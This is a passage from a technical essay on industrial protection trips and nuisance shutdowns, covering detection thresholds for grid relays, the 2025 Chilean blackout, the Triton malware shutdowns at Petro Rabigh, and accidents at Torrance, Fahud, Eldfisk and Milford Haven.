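Bypassing the check has a different effect from bypassing the detector on the turbine. If staff stop trusting the check and disable it, the relay goes back to tripping on its own rule, so the line loses its protection against false trips but is still protected against real faults. Saber and colleagues suggest that attackers might carry out these attacks to undermine trust in learned models. An attacker who succeeded could then trip lines with false readings that the check would have caught easily.

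### Choosing when to block a trip

Suppose the check estimates a probability p that the readings are falsified, and blocks the trip when p exceeds a threshold c. Raising c lets more real faults through to the breaker, but also more attacks. If an unneeded trip costs T and blocking a needed one costs F, the check should block only when

p × T > (1 − p) × F

which gives c = F ÷ (F + T). If blocking a needed trip is 20 times as costly as an unneeded trip, c is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95. The check then blocks only when it is very confident, and an attacker has to bring its confidence down only slightly.

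Khaw and colleagues also favoured tripping. They set their detector's threshold at 1.5 times the largest error it made on the training data, so that it would rarely mistake a real fault for an attack. This makes sense because a differential relay is often a line's main protection. Backup relays usually respond more slowly, and a fault that lasts longer can do more damage and make the grid unstable.

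The estimate of p also depends on how common attacks are. In Saber and colleagues' data, 47% of the samples were attacks. In a hypothetical case, a model trained on such data gives a 90% probability of an attack, but the real grid has only one attack for every 100 faults. Correcting for the difference in attack rates lowers the probability to about 9%. A check that blocked the trip based on the uncorrected figure would usually be blocking a trip caused by a real fault.

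Even a very accurate check could do more harm than good if attacks are rare enough. If a company's lines have 2,000 faults a year and the check wrongly rejects 0.63% of them, the error rate of Elgamal and colleagues' network in noisy conditions, it blocks about 13 needed trips a year. That would be justified only if the company faced many false-trip attacks or if each one could do very serious damage.

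### An unneeded line trip in Chile, 2025

On 25 February 2025, an unneeded trip took down Chile's whole national grid when differential relays disconnected both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line that had no fault. No learned detector was involved, and there was no evidence of an attack. According to Reuters' *Chile Power Outage Plunges Capital Into Darkness, Hits Major Copper Mines* (2025), the interior minister dismissed speculation about a cyberattack.

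The grid operator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), traces the trip to the relays' communication channel. The main channel had failed, so the differential function in one of the line's two sets of relays was inactive. The second set was working normally over a backup channel. While staff from Interchile, the line's owner, were trying to restore the main channel, the function restarted and tripped both circuits. According to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025), the operator later complained that the staff had worked on the channel without notice or a work permit. When the failure study came out, Interchile was still investigating why the relays had behaved this way.

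The line was carrying about 1,800 megawatts. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, by an engineer at the grid operator (Velar, 2025), puts this at 90% of the line's capacity. The power surged onto a weaker 220-kilovolt route, whose own protection disconnected it in less than two seconds, splitting the country's grid in two. The southern part had too little generation and collapsed within about five seconds. The northern part had too much and collapsed after about four minutes. All 11,066 megawatts of demand lost supply, which took up to 24 hours to return completely. The government declared a state of emergency and a curfew, pv magazine (2025) reported.

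The false trip was only one cause of the blackout. Velar found that 1,450 megawatts of generation had disconnected too early and that the load-shedding scheme had partly failed. In *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout*, Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) simulated the same event with every generator and emergency scheme following the rules, and concluded that the country could probably have avoided a complete collapse. They work for the grid operator, which has an interest in who is blamed. As of November 2026, Chile had not settled who was responsible. In *A casi dos años del apagón del 25F, aún no se zanja*, Peña (2026) reports an expert's estimate that compensation could reach $120 million to $140 million.

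A learned check based on local current might have blocked the trip, since the current at each end was that of a healthy line. Requiring both sets of relays to agree might also have prevented it, but then the failure of either set could block a needed trip.

The event also complicates the choice of threshold. Chile's operator ran the grid to survive the loss of any single major component, but this time it lost two circuits at once. The same trip might have done little harm on a night when the line carried little power. The harm T therefore depends on the state of the grid, but the relay's threshold is fixed. An attacker who can choose when to cause the trip would do so when the line is heavily loaded.

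## Petro Rabigh, 2017: two attacker-caused shutdowns, the first taken for a fault

In 2017 intruders twice caused shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They were installing malware, later named Triton or Trisis, in the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system, and they probably did not intend either shutdown. The controllers stopped the plant because fixed checks on their own operation failed, and no machine-learning detector was involved.

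US prosecutors have not named the refinery, and *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reported that nobody had confidently identified it. However, Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) and the fullest press account, by the energy news service E&E News, both name it as Petro Rabigh.

### The two trips

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017 and reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers on 29 May. On 2 June they installed an early version of Triton on one controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault, and an emergency shutdown followed. Everything else seemed to be working normally. Engineers attributed the trip to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week.

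On 4 August the intruders installed a new version of their malware, which spread to other controllers. This time six controllers tripped. The control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, E&E News reports. Petro Rabigh called in a team from its part-owner, Saudi Aramco. The team, which included the security specialist Julian Gutmanis, found the malware.

Gutmanis described the investigation at a conference in 2019. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) and CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reported the talk. The published accounts differ on several details.

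| Detail | Idaho National Laboratory | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the first trip | 2 June, which was a Friday | A Saturday (Dark Reading, CyberScoop, E&E News) |
| Day of the second trip | 4 August | 7 August (Dark Reading) |
| What happened at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August | The intruders installed or activated the malware | Two shutdown systems tripped (E&E News) |
| Time out of operation | 7 days, then 10 days | About a week each time (CyberScoop) |
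| Extent of the second shutdown | The whole refinery in one passage, part of the complex in another | Part of the complex (E&E News) |

The cost is even less certain. Idaho National Laboratory, citing the company's accounts, puts the lost revenue from the second shutdown at about $938,000. But the financial news site Argaam reports company revenue of 15.5 billion riyals for the first half of 2017, or about $23 million a day. At that rate, $938,000 is about one hour of revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-day stoppage of even a small part of the complex. Gross profit in the same half-year was about $1 million a day, so stopping the whole complex for ten days might have cost roughly $10 million in profit, before any repair or restart costs.

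Ordinary faults at the same site cost far more than $938,000. A power and steam failure in 2013 damaged furnaces and cost $67 million, according to the trade journal MEES. An air-supply failure cost $8 million (Suratman, *Saudi Arabia's Petro Rabigh forced to shut ops at petchem complex*, 2014), and unscheduled maintenance on one unit cost $26.7 million (The Peninsula, *Saudi PetroRabigh says restarts VDU after unscheduled maintenance*, 2015). A turbine generator fault in 2016 cost 350 million riyals, or about $93 million (EFG Hermes, *Petro Rabigh restarts operations at its ethane cracker*). None of these reports mentions an attacker or a learned detector.

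### Why a controller that fails its own checks stops the plant

Each of these controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, contains three processors. The processors run the same program separately and regularly compare their data and programs, as the security firm Midnight Blue (2018) explains. If one processor has a different sensor reading, the other two outvote it, so a single bad reading does not stop the plant. A mismatch between the programs is more serious, because the controller may then not respond correctly in an emergency. In August the programs failed this comparison, and the controllers went into a safe state that shut down the process.

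Designers could instead have the system raise an alarm and let the plant keep running. In Goteti's pressure vessel, losing the trip cuts the expected time between ruptures from 100,000 years to 1,000. Running without it for a week adds a rupture risk of about 1 in 52,000, so an engineer might reasonably prefer to keep producing while someone replaces the part.

That calculation assumes a random fault, but the intruders at Petro Rabigh had also broken into the ordinary control system and might have been able to cause the emergency themselves. The controller cannot distinguish a worn-out part from tampering, so stopping is the safer response to both.

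The published accounts also differ on whether the first shutdown was automatic. The podcast Darknet Diaries describes an alert that led engineers to shut down the plant themselves. US prosecutors describe both shutdowns as automatic.

Whether these were nuisance trips depends on what counts as a dangerous condition. E&E News calls the August trip a last effort to prevent a gas release and explosion, and Idaho National Laboratory repeats this, citing E&E News. But E&E News also reports that control room staff saw nothing wrong, so the process was apparently running normally even though its protection was compromised. An analyst using STPA-Sec would judge the trip correct if the listed hazards included "the plant runs without working protection", and unneeded if they included only dangerous temperatures, pressures and flows.

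### What the intruders wanted

In December 2017 FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh had hired, said it believed the intruders had caused the shutdown inadvertently while learning how the system worked (Fortune, 2017). US prosecutors later took a similar view of the trips in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (March 2022). They also allege that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while it appeared normal, which would have allowed them to damage the refinery and injure people.

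The intruders' methods support the view that they did not want a shutdown. The SANS Institute points out that an attacker inside a safety controller can force a shutdown or prevent a needed one, and forcing one would have been much easier. The intruders' tools could halt a controller's program, but they instead tried several times to load particular instructions, and their software tried to restore the controller if it detected an error.

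It is less clear what the intruders meant to do with working access. Midnight Blue thinks that breaking into both the control system and the safety system suggests a plan to cause serious damage, but calls the intent speculative because investigators recovered no final program that would have done the damage. The intruders may have wanted to keep their access for a later conflict. Gutmanis thought the refinery might have been a testing ground for attacks elsewhere.

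The trips may still have been useful to the attackers. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, prosecutors allege that several weeks after the second shutdown, the accused broke into a file server to look for information on how the refinery had responded. Such records might show how long a restart takes and what staff check first, which could help an attacker who wanted to cause trips deliberately.

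### Did the protection work?

In one sense the safety system worked both times. Its controllers detected a problem and the plant stopped, with no explosion or toxic release. The second shutdown also led investigators to malware that might otherwise have stayed hidden until the intruders used it.

But the June trip did not expose the intruders, even though it came within minutes of their tampering. A trip stops the process, and people then have to find out what caused it. The shutdown protected the plant only until it restarted that month, when the intruders were still in the network and could try again.

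The checks also exposed the intruders partly because they made mistakes. Triton included a step to disable one of the controller's memory checks, according to Idaho National Laboratory, so a more careful version might not have caused a trip. Gutmanis said the company had been lucky.

A less favourable reading is that a plant accustomed to nuisance trips will explain away one that matters. The best evidence for this is how operators responded to alarms as the intruders loaded their software. The alarms correctly showed that the controllers were in a mode that allowed program changes, but operators dismissed them because their procedures only required them to acknowledge these alarms once a day.

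The evidence that staff were used to unnecessary trips is weaker. The site had a costly stoppage every year from 2013 to 2016, but the known causes were equipment and utility problems, not false trips. Nobody seems to have published how often its safety controllers tripped unnecessarily. A simpler explanation for the misdiagnosis is that nobody had publicly documented malware in a safety controller before, and investigators were looking for broken parts. Gutmanis said the June investigation included mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis.

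Accounts differ on whether anyone found a mechanical fault. Gutmanis said Schneider had examined the controller, studied its data in a laboratory and dealt with what it took to be a mechanical problem. Schneider told Dark Reading that it was not on site in June, and that the refinery removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault and returned them. E&E News reports a third version, in which Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant before taking the controller away. If Schneider's version is correct, the laboratory's result left the trip unexplained and was a reason to keep investigating.

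The August trip was much harder to dismiss because six controllers tripped on the same day. If each controller trips because of a random fault once in ten years, the chance that a particular one trips on a given day is 1 in 3,650, and the chance that two particular ones both trip that day is about 1 in 13 million. Six could not plausibly have tripped by coincidence, so something must have affected them all, such as a power problem, a bad software change or an intruder. Schneider says the refinery suspected a cyberattack this time and asked for help.

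The two trips were 63 days apart. In that time the intruders ran their programs repeatedly, stole more passwords and prepared the new version. They could also see that nobody was looking for them. An attacker who deliberately caused a single unneeded trip could learn from the plant's response whether anyone was looking for intruders.

### Investigating an unexplained trip

Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs of the intrusion that came before the August trip, and considers 14 of them relatively likely to have been noticed. It estimates that spotting these earlier could have cut the time to recognise the attack to less than ten days. The list was made with hindsight. Some of the signs, such as remote logins, also occur during ordinary maintenance, and if every one raised an alarm, most of the alarms would be false. After an unexplained trip, however, an attack is more likely than on an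 ordinary day, and investigators have a particular time and machine to examine.

The laboratory's list and Gutmanis's account suggest the following questions.

| Question | What there was to find at Petro Rabigh |
|---|---|
| Does the program in the controller's memory match a trusted copy? | Unknown programs |
| Did anyone change the controller's software just before the trip, and did they have permission? | An installation that no engineer had authorised, minutes before the June trip |
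| Did the controller's physical key allow program changes? | Yes |
| Who had connected to the engineering workstation? | Remote sessions from the office network |
| Had other security software raised any alerts? | Antivirus alerts about a password-stealing tool |

Investigators should first copy the controller's memory while it still has power, if they can do so safely. Triton ran only in working memory, and Schneider says that disconnecting the processors from power erased it, which left no way to establish whether an attack had caused the June failure. Removing a suspect part and sending it to the manufacturer is normal, but here it destroyed the best evidence. Investigators should also save the workstation's logs and examine the controllers that did not trip, since an intruder who can reach one controller from a workstation can probably reach others.

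The investigation needs security specialists as well as engineers. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to recognise possible attacks when they deal with faults, and planning how to call in outside help. Gutmanis's team arrived knowing neither the network nor the staff, and had to reconstruct events from interviews. Gutmanis also criticised Schneider for recommending, after the June trip, a move to a more secure network design. Making that move while intruders were still in the network could have exposed administrators' passwords to them.

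A refinery losing $23 million a day in sales will not stay shut until every question is answered, so the decision to restart has to be separate from the decision to close the investigation. Engineers could reload the controllers from a trusted copy, disconnect the workstation and turn the keys to the position that blocks program changes. The security firm Dragos says in a report on the Senate Energy Committee website that that key position would have prevented arbitrary changes to the controller's logic. Jeffries and colleagues write that relief valves and other mechanical protection can reduce the risk of running the plant while staff restore the safety system, and that people may have to watch the process and be ready to stop it by hand.

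The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever the key is in a position that allows program changes. Petro Rabigh's operators already saw such alarms and only had to acknowledge them. The advice would help only if the procedure also required someone to find out why the key was in that position and turn it back.

A plant can investigate trips this thoroughly only if unexplained ones are rare. Staff could reserve the full investigation for when tests find no fault, several controllers trip together, or the software has changed without a record. A learned detector that raises three false alarms a day would exhaust any investigating team within weeks, and an attacker could cause more. Engineers who let such a detector trigger trips would have to set its threshold high enough, or require enough other evidence, to keep those trips few enough for staff to investigate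 each one.

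## Fahud and Torrance: how a stopped plant becomes a dangerous one

Both shutdowns at Petro Rabigh left the refinery idle but undamaged. At an oil station in Fahud, Oman, in 2018, and a refinery in Torrance, California, in 2015, however, equipment trips were followed by accidents. Neither accident involved an attacker or a learned detector, and real problems caused the trips. But a nuisance trip relies on the same valves, steam and people as a real one, and can go wrong in the same ways.

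### Valves that failed at Fahud

Petroleum Development Oman's Fahud station treats crude oil so that it gives off less gas in storage. On 9 February 2018, a dip in the power supply tripped the station. Emergency shutdown valves should then have cut off the incoming crude, but they failed, according to *Incident Results in Evaluation of Functional Safety Life Cycle*, JPT's summary of the company's paper.

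Oil kept flowing into the station after it had stopped, and the pressure in the inlet pipework rose. A relief valve opened and sent the oil to the flare, a tall stack that burns off unwanted gas. A drum below the flare is supposed to catch any liquid, but it filled up, and burning oil came out of the stack as fireballs. Operators regained control by shutting off the incoming streams by hand. Nobody was hurt and no equipment was damaged.

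The investigators found that the safety system was designed well enough, but that the company had not been rigorous about later work on it, such as testing and maintenance. The company rewrote its test procedures. It also called for partial-stroke tests, which move a valve part of the way to check that it isn't stuck, and for leak tests on closed valves.

### Two days on standby at Torrance

The unit that exploded at Torrance was a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol using a hot powdered catalyst. The powder circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns carbon deposits off it. The oil vapour and the air must stay apart. The regenerator's exhaust gas drives a turbine called the expander, then passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which collects dust on charged plates that spark in normal use.

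*ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, describes the sequence. On 16 February 2015 the expander's vibration reached its limit, and the control system automatically put the unit into a standby state that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The oil feed stopped, but oil remained in the main distillation column and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers were supposed to keep oil vapour away from the air side. One was a plug of catalyst resting on a closed valve between the reactor and the regenerator. The other was steam, which kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the column.

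The plug leaked away within minutes. Six years of flowing catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve's interior, so it could no longer seal. When ExxonMobil estimated the valve's reliability, it assumed an overhaul every four to five years. Staff had tested the valve by partly closing it, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal.

After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to open it. They reused a written exception to the safety rules that dated from 2012, when staff had done a similar job without trouble. Nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as it had been then.

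| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for Safe Park | Power outage | Expander vibration |
| Catalyst plug | Held | Leaked away |
| Main column pressure | About half the 2015 figure | About 8.5 psi above atmospheric |
| Steam to the reactor's inlet pipe during the work | 6,500 to 7,000 pounds an hour | Cut to about 7,500 pounds an hour |
| Result | No oil reached the air side | Explosion |

The column pressure was higher in 2015 because a heat exchanger was leaking light oil into the column. Staff should have cleaned and inspected the exchanger in 2013, but a valve needed to isolate it would not close fully. The 2012 document allowed the steam flow to fall as low as 2,000 pounds an hour, a figure nobody had calculated. An operator asked whether the figure should be much higher, and a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

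On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a joint that workers had opened beside the expander, so a supervisor had the steam flow cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500. The reactor's pressure fell below the column's, and oil vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator. Workers' gas monitors went off, and operators began an evacuation and raised the steam flow again, but the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

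Four contractors were injured while running away and needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

### What can go wrong after a trip

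A trip works only if the right valves move. Valves that stay open for months or years may stick or wear without anyone noticing, and every trip, needed or not, requires them to move. Woodside Energy (2025) reported to the Australian regulator, NOPSEMA, that a failed flame detector caused an emergency shutdown at the North Rankin gas complex in April 2025, and that checks afterwards found two valves below their required standard. Another incident report, published by NOPSEMA, describes three faulty valves at a facility that had lost main power. Two had stuck about three-quarters open. The third took 59 seconds to close instead of 3, and the process allowed only 60. Nothing leaked in that case.

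Standby can be more dangerous than either running or a full stop, because it depends on barriers that normal running does not use. ExxonMobil's reviews of catalyst valve erosion and heat exchanger leaks had listed only financial consequences, and the CSB found that the valve review had considered only normal operation. At a chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks and staff believed it was isolated. Steam leaking through manual valves heated the 1,200 gallons of chemical still inside until it exploded, injuring three workers, according to a CSB digest of start-up and shutdown accidents.

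Restarting takes the plant through conditions that normal running avoids. Tanks may be empty, hand-operated valves may be in the wrong position, and operators may be tired after a long shutdown and under pressure to resume production, according to *Startup Hazards* (2005), a bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The CSB digest includes a failed start-up at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001. Mechanical trouble sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic into a holding vessel, where it gave off gas and blocked the vent. Twelve hours later, the vessel's cover and hot plastic hit workers as they opened it, killing three.

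In August 2014, a restart after an unneeded trip went wrong at Eldfisk, a group of linked oil platforms in the Norwegian North Sea. The trip began when a single output card in the emergency shutdown system failed. Because of a design error, that card controlled the battery supply to both halves of the backup power system, so its failure shut down the platforms. No attacker or learned detector was involved. The Norwegian regulator Havtil's *Report of the investigation into an unplanned emergency shutdown* (2015) describes what followed.

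Staff began preparing to restart that afternoon, in a control room that had reached 35°C. The night shift came on at seven without extra rest, although some of them had spent the day dealing with the shutdown. A valve that had opened to release pressure stayed open, and the control room had no single display showing the position of all such valves. When production resumed, oil flowed through the open valve into the flare system, then into the drains and the sea. Level alarms sounded for about 90 minutes and sometimes contradicted each other. Operators assumed the liquid was left over from the shutdown. Between 50 and 70 cubic metres of oil escaped.

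Temperature changes can also damage equipment. Where a thick metal part joins a thin one, the two heat and cool at different rates, so they expand and contract unevenly and strain against each other. Repeated cycles can start a crack and make it grow. Engineers often estimate the fraction of a part's life used up by dividing the number of cycles so far by the number it can withstand. In an invented example, a part that can withstand 1,000 full cycles would use 4% of its life in 20 years at two shutdowns a year, and 24% at twelve a year. A few induced trips are therefore unlikely to break sound metal, but they might break a part that already has a crack.

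Trips can expose other hidden weaknesses. In *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (2017), the insurance engineers Jarvis and Goddard found eight large losses in which the changing conditions of a start-up revealed weaknesses that steady running had hidden. They grouped many kinds of damage together, including corrosion and poor bolting, so the eight cases are not a count of fatigue failures alone.

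A trip may also endanger other units that depend on the stopped one for steam, power or cooling, even if the stopped unit is itself safe. NOPSEMA records a 2018 incident in Australia in which a boiler tripped for lack of fuel, the falling steam pressure tripped a generator, and the whole facility lost power. The shutdown at Eldfisk also cut main and emergency power to Embla, a separate platform with 17 people on board, and Embla lost vital safety systems.

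### How many accidents happen outside normal running

The clearest figures come from Jarvis and Goddard, who examined 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015 at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical plants. Each cost more than $50 million in damage and lost business. The first two figures below are calculated from their percentages.

| What the plant was doing | Losses |
|---|---|
| Running normally | 36 |
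| Undergoing maintenance | 17 |
| Starting up | 19 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| Other planned but infrequent operations | 2 |
| Responding to a failure of power, steam or cooling, or to an equipment trip | 8 |
| Clearing blockages, running outside safe limits, or in another abnormal state | 9 |

Excluding those during maintenance, 47 of the 100 losses happened outside normal running. None happened during a planned shutdown, which suggests that an orderly stop is much safer than a restart.

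The sample includes only expensive losses with enough information to classify, so it would miss an accident that killed several people but did little damage. Jarvis and Goddard do not say how long plants spent in each state, so the table gives shares rather than rates. The table also does not separate restarts after a trip from start-ups after planned maintenance. They caution against treating it as a detailed statistical analysis.

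*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) extends the review to 140 losses, but its percentages come from the earlier set of 100, so they are not independent confirmation.

Other common figures are older than they look. According to Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in unusual operations, yet more than half of process safety incidents happen then. Taking the figures as exactly 10% and 50%, the hourly rate of incidents would be

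(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 9

times the rate in normal running. But the article takes its data from an analysis published in 1998. The CSB's digest cites the article as a 2010 study of refinery incidents. The digest also repeats an estimate that incidents are five times as common during start-up, which goes back to a 1992 list of large property losses.

A different sample gives a much smaller share. CCPS counted 38 major incidents that the CSB investigated between 1998 and 2005, and only three (8%) happened while continuous equipment was starting up, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The count of three leaves out start-ups of batch processes and maintenance after a power outage, which caused other serious incidents.

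ExxonMobil knew about the problem before the 2015 accident at Torrance. Two of its engineers wrote the *Chemical Processing* article, which describes a method for reviewing unusual operations step by step and reports that more than 90% of the company's manufacturing sites had finished a first round of these reviews. Yet when the accident happened, the refinery had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating safely while in it.

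### What extra trips add to the risk

A simple calculation shows how trips could raise the expected number of accidents. Let B be the number of accidents a year that have nothing to do with trips, and n the number of trips a year. On each trip, a shutdown valve fails with probability v, and such a failure becomes an accident with probability e. Standby and restart together cause an accident with probability s. The expected number of accidents a year is then

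A = B + n × (v × e + s)

In this example, B is 0.002, v is 1 in 100, e is 1 in 20 and s is 1 in 2,000. The value of v matches Goteti's figure for a trip that fails, and the others are invented.

| Trips a year | From failed valves | From standby and restart | All accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 12 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 71 years |

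With these numbers, ten extra trips a year make accidents 3.5 times as frequent, even though each trip adds only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident.

The valve figure for twelve trips is too high if staff repair the faults they find. Suppose a valve breaks once in 50 years and staff test it every year. It then stays broken for half a year, on average, before a test reveals the fault, which gives the 1 in 100 chance. But a trip also reveals the fault, and if staff repair the valve straight away, each breakage can spoil only one trip. That limits spoiled trips to 0.02 a year, however many trips there are. The valves then contribute at most 0.001 accidents a year, and the total for twelve trips falls to 0.009, or one in 111 years.

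Nuisance trips can therefore serve as useful tests, as they did at North Rankin. They may also give operators practice. Clarke points out that operators at reliable plants can work for years without an emergency. But revealing a fault helps only if someone acts on it. At Torrance, managers knew that the catalyst valve was leaking. One wrote a note asking whether the leak invalidated the 2012 document, but the work continued.

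The calculation also treats the trips as unrelated to the plant's state, but an attacker could time them for when maintenance was overdue or staff were busy with another problem.

### Using safety equipment to cause harm

Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues at the University of Bologna have studied what an attacker could do with a plant's own protection. *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system* (2021) presents their method for working backwards from harmful events to their causes. An analyst divides the plant into sections and lists the valves, pumps and other machines that someone could control remotely. The analyst then lists harmful events, such as a shutdown or a leak, and rates how severe each would be. For the worst events, the analyst works out which combinations of commands could cause them and which safeguards would prevent them.

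The method assumes that the attacker has taken over both the ordinary control system and the safety instrumented system. The researchers applied it on paper to the design of an offshore platform that compresses gas, without attacking real equipment or including a learned detector. They found that an attacker could cause harmful events by using active safety barriers, which work only when a signal or a person triggers them. Manipulating a single component could be enough to cause a severe event, and the safety instrumented system was the most critical part of the network.

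The platform's shutdown valves close if they lose their signal, a valve that releases pressure opens, and the gas turbine driving the compressors stops. Those are sensible responses to a random fault, but they also let an attacker stop the platform just by cutting signals. Someone who reprogrammed the turbine's controller could start and stop it repeatedly.

Passive barriers, such as relief valves and discs that burst at a set pressure, work without the control system, so an attacker cannot manipulate them remotely. However, they can be overwhelmed. The relief valve at Fahud opened as it should, and the oil then overfilled the drum downstream.

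Iaiani and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these events is, and they assume the attacker has full control of the safety system, which would be hard to get. If a machine-learning detector could trip the platform, an attacker might be able to close the same valves with false readings alone.

### The case for tripping anyway

Havtil notes that an emergency shutdown will not normally have serious consequences, so these risks don't mean that operators should avoid trips. The Eldfisk shutdown caused no serious harm by itself, and the oil spill came from the restart.

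Stopping a plant too slowly also makes accidents worse. In 25 of the 100 losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied, staff could not isolate or shut down the plant quickly because it lacked remotely operated isolation valves, which made the loss significantly larger. In six, someone had bypassed a safety device.

Overriding protection has killed people. In 2004 an operator at Formosa Plastics in Illinois apparently went to the wrong reactor and tried to drain it. The reactor was under pressure, so an interlock, which blocks an action when conditions are unsafe, was holding its bottom valve shut. The operator used a bypass to open the valve, and flammable gas escaped and exploded, killing five workers. This was a bypass rather than a refusal to trip, but the interlock was working correctly and would have kept the plant safe if left in force. Clarke, who recounts the case, recommends that companies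 never penalise operators for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too unclear for comfort.

Torrance is a closer example of reluctance to shut down fully. CSB found that ExxonMobil kept the unit in Safe Park partly because it could restart faster from there, and partly because managers thought a full shutdown might expose staff to greater hazards. Full shutdowns do carry hazards, but nobody had compared them with the danger of staying in Safe Park after losing one of the two barriers.

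That comparison can be put in simple terms. Suppose p is the chance that an alarm is real, H is the chance of an accident if staff ignore a real one, and t is the chance that tripping causes an accident. On safety grounds alone, a trip is the better choice when

p × H > t

If H is 0.5 and t is 0.001, as in the earlier example, tripping is safer whenever the alarm has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. If tripping instead puts the plant into a standby state with a 1 in 20 chance of an accident, the threshold rises to 10%. The values of H and the standby risk are invented, but they show that the condition of the stopped plant matters as much as the reliability of the alarm.

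Several features determine how large t is.

| Feature | Tripping is safer if | Tripping is riskier if |
|---|---|---|
| Material and energy | Feed stops and the process cools by itself | Feed keeps arriving, or a reaction continues |
| Stopped state | Equipment is isolated and empty | Equipment stays hot and full, near live ignition sources |
| Shutdown valves | Recent tests show that they close and seal | Tests are overdue or check only movement |
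| Connected units | They have their own steam, power and cooling | They depend on the unit that stops |
| Restart | Rested staff check each step | Tired staff hurry to resume production |

These features can change while the trip stays the same. Putting the Torrance unit into Safe Park was safe in 2012 but dangerous in 2015, mostly because of a worn valve and a leaking heat exchanger. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* therefore recommended that when ExxonMobil runs safety-critical equipment past its maintenance date, it assess the risk in every operating mode, including standby.

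According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure and changed the control logic so that the precipitator loses power whenever the unit's main air blower stops. The trip in February 2015 stopped that blower two days before the explosion, so the same trip today would also cut power to the precipitator, the source of the sparks.

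## Milford Haven, Deepwater Horizon and detection rules: how alarms come to be ignored or switched off

The comparison between tripping the plant and keeping it running assumes that staff act on alarms, but sometimes they cannot keep up with them or have switched them off. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators had more alarms than they could read. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, according to testimony, the crew had silenced an alarm so that people could sleep. Over nine years, the maintainers of a public collection of computer-security rules have added exceptions to reduce false alarms and have rarely removed those exceptions. None of these cases involved induced alarms or a machine-learning detector.

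### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the refinery. A valve on the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel overfilled. The excess went to the flare system, where a pipe failed, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded about five hours after the storm.

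In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to *Better Alarm Handling*, an information sheet from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

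Most of the alarms probably reported real effects of the upset, so the operators' difficulty was finding the important ones rather than believing them.

The usual limits on alarm rates come from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users that is now in its fourth edition (*Alarm Systems*, 2024). The figures below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which uses earlier editions of both.

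| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

Under this guidance, an alarm flood typically begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The average target of one alarm per ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, act, and see the reading recover. At that rate, the two operators at Milford Haven could have handled about two alarms in the time they received 275. Even if the alarms had been split equally between them, each operator would have received them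 at 12 times the flood threshold.

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, floods of hundreds of alarms per ten minutes, lasting for hours, are common. An induced flood might therefore look much like an ordinary one.

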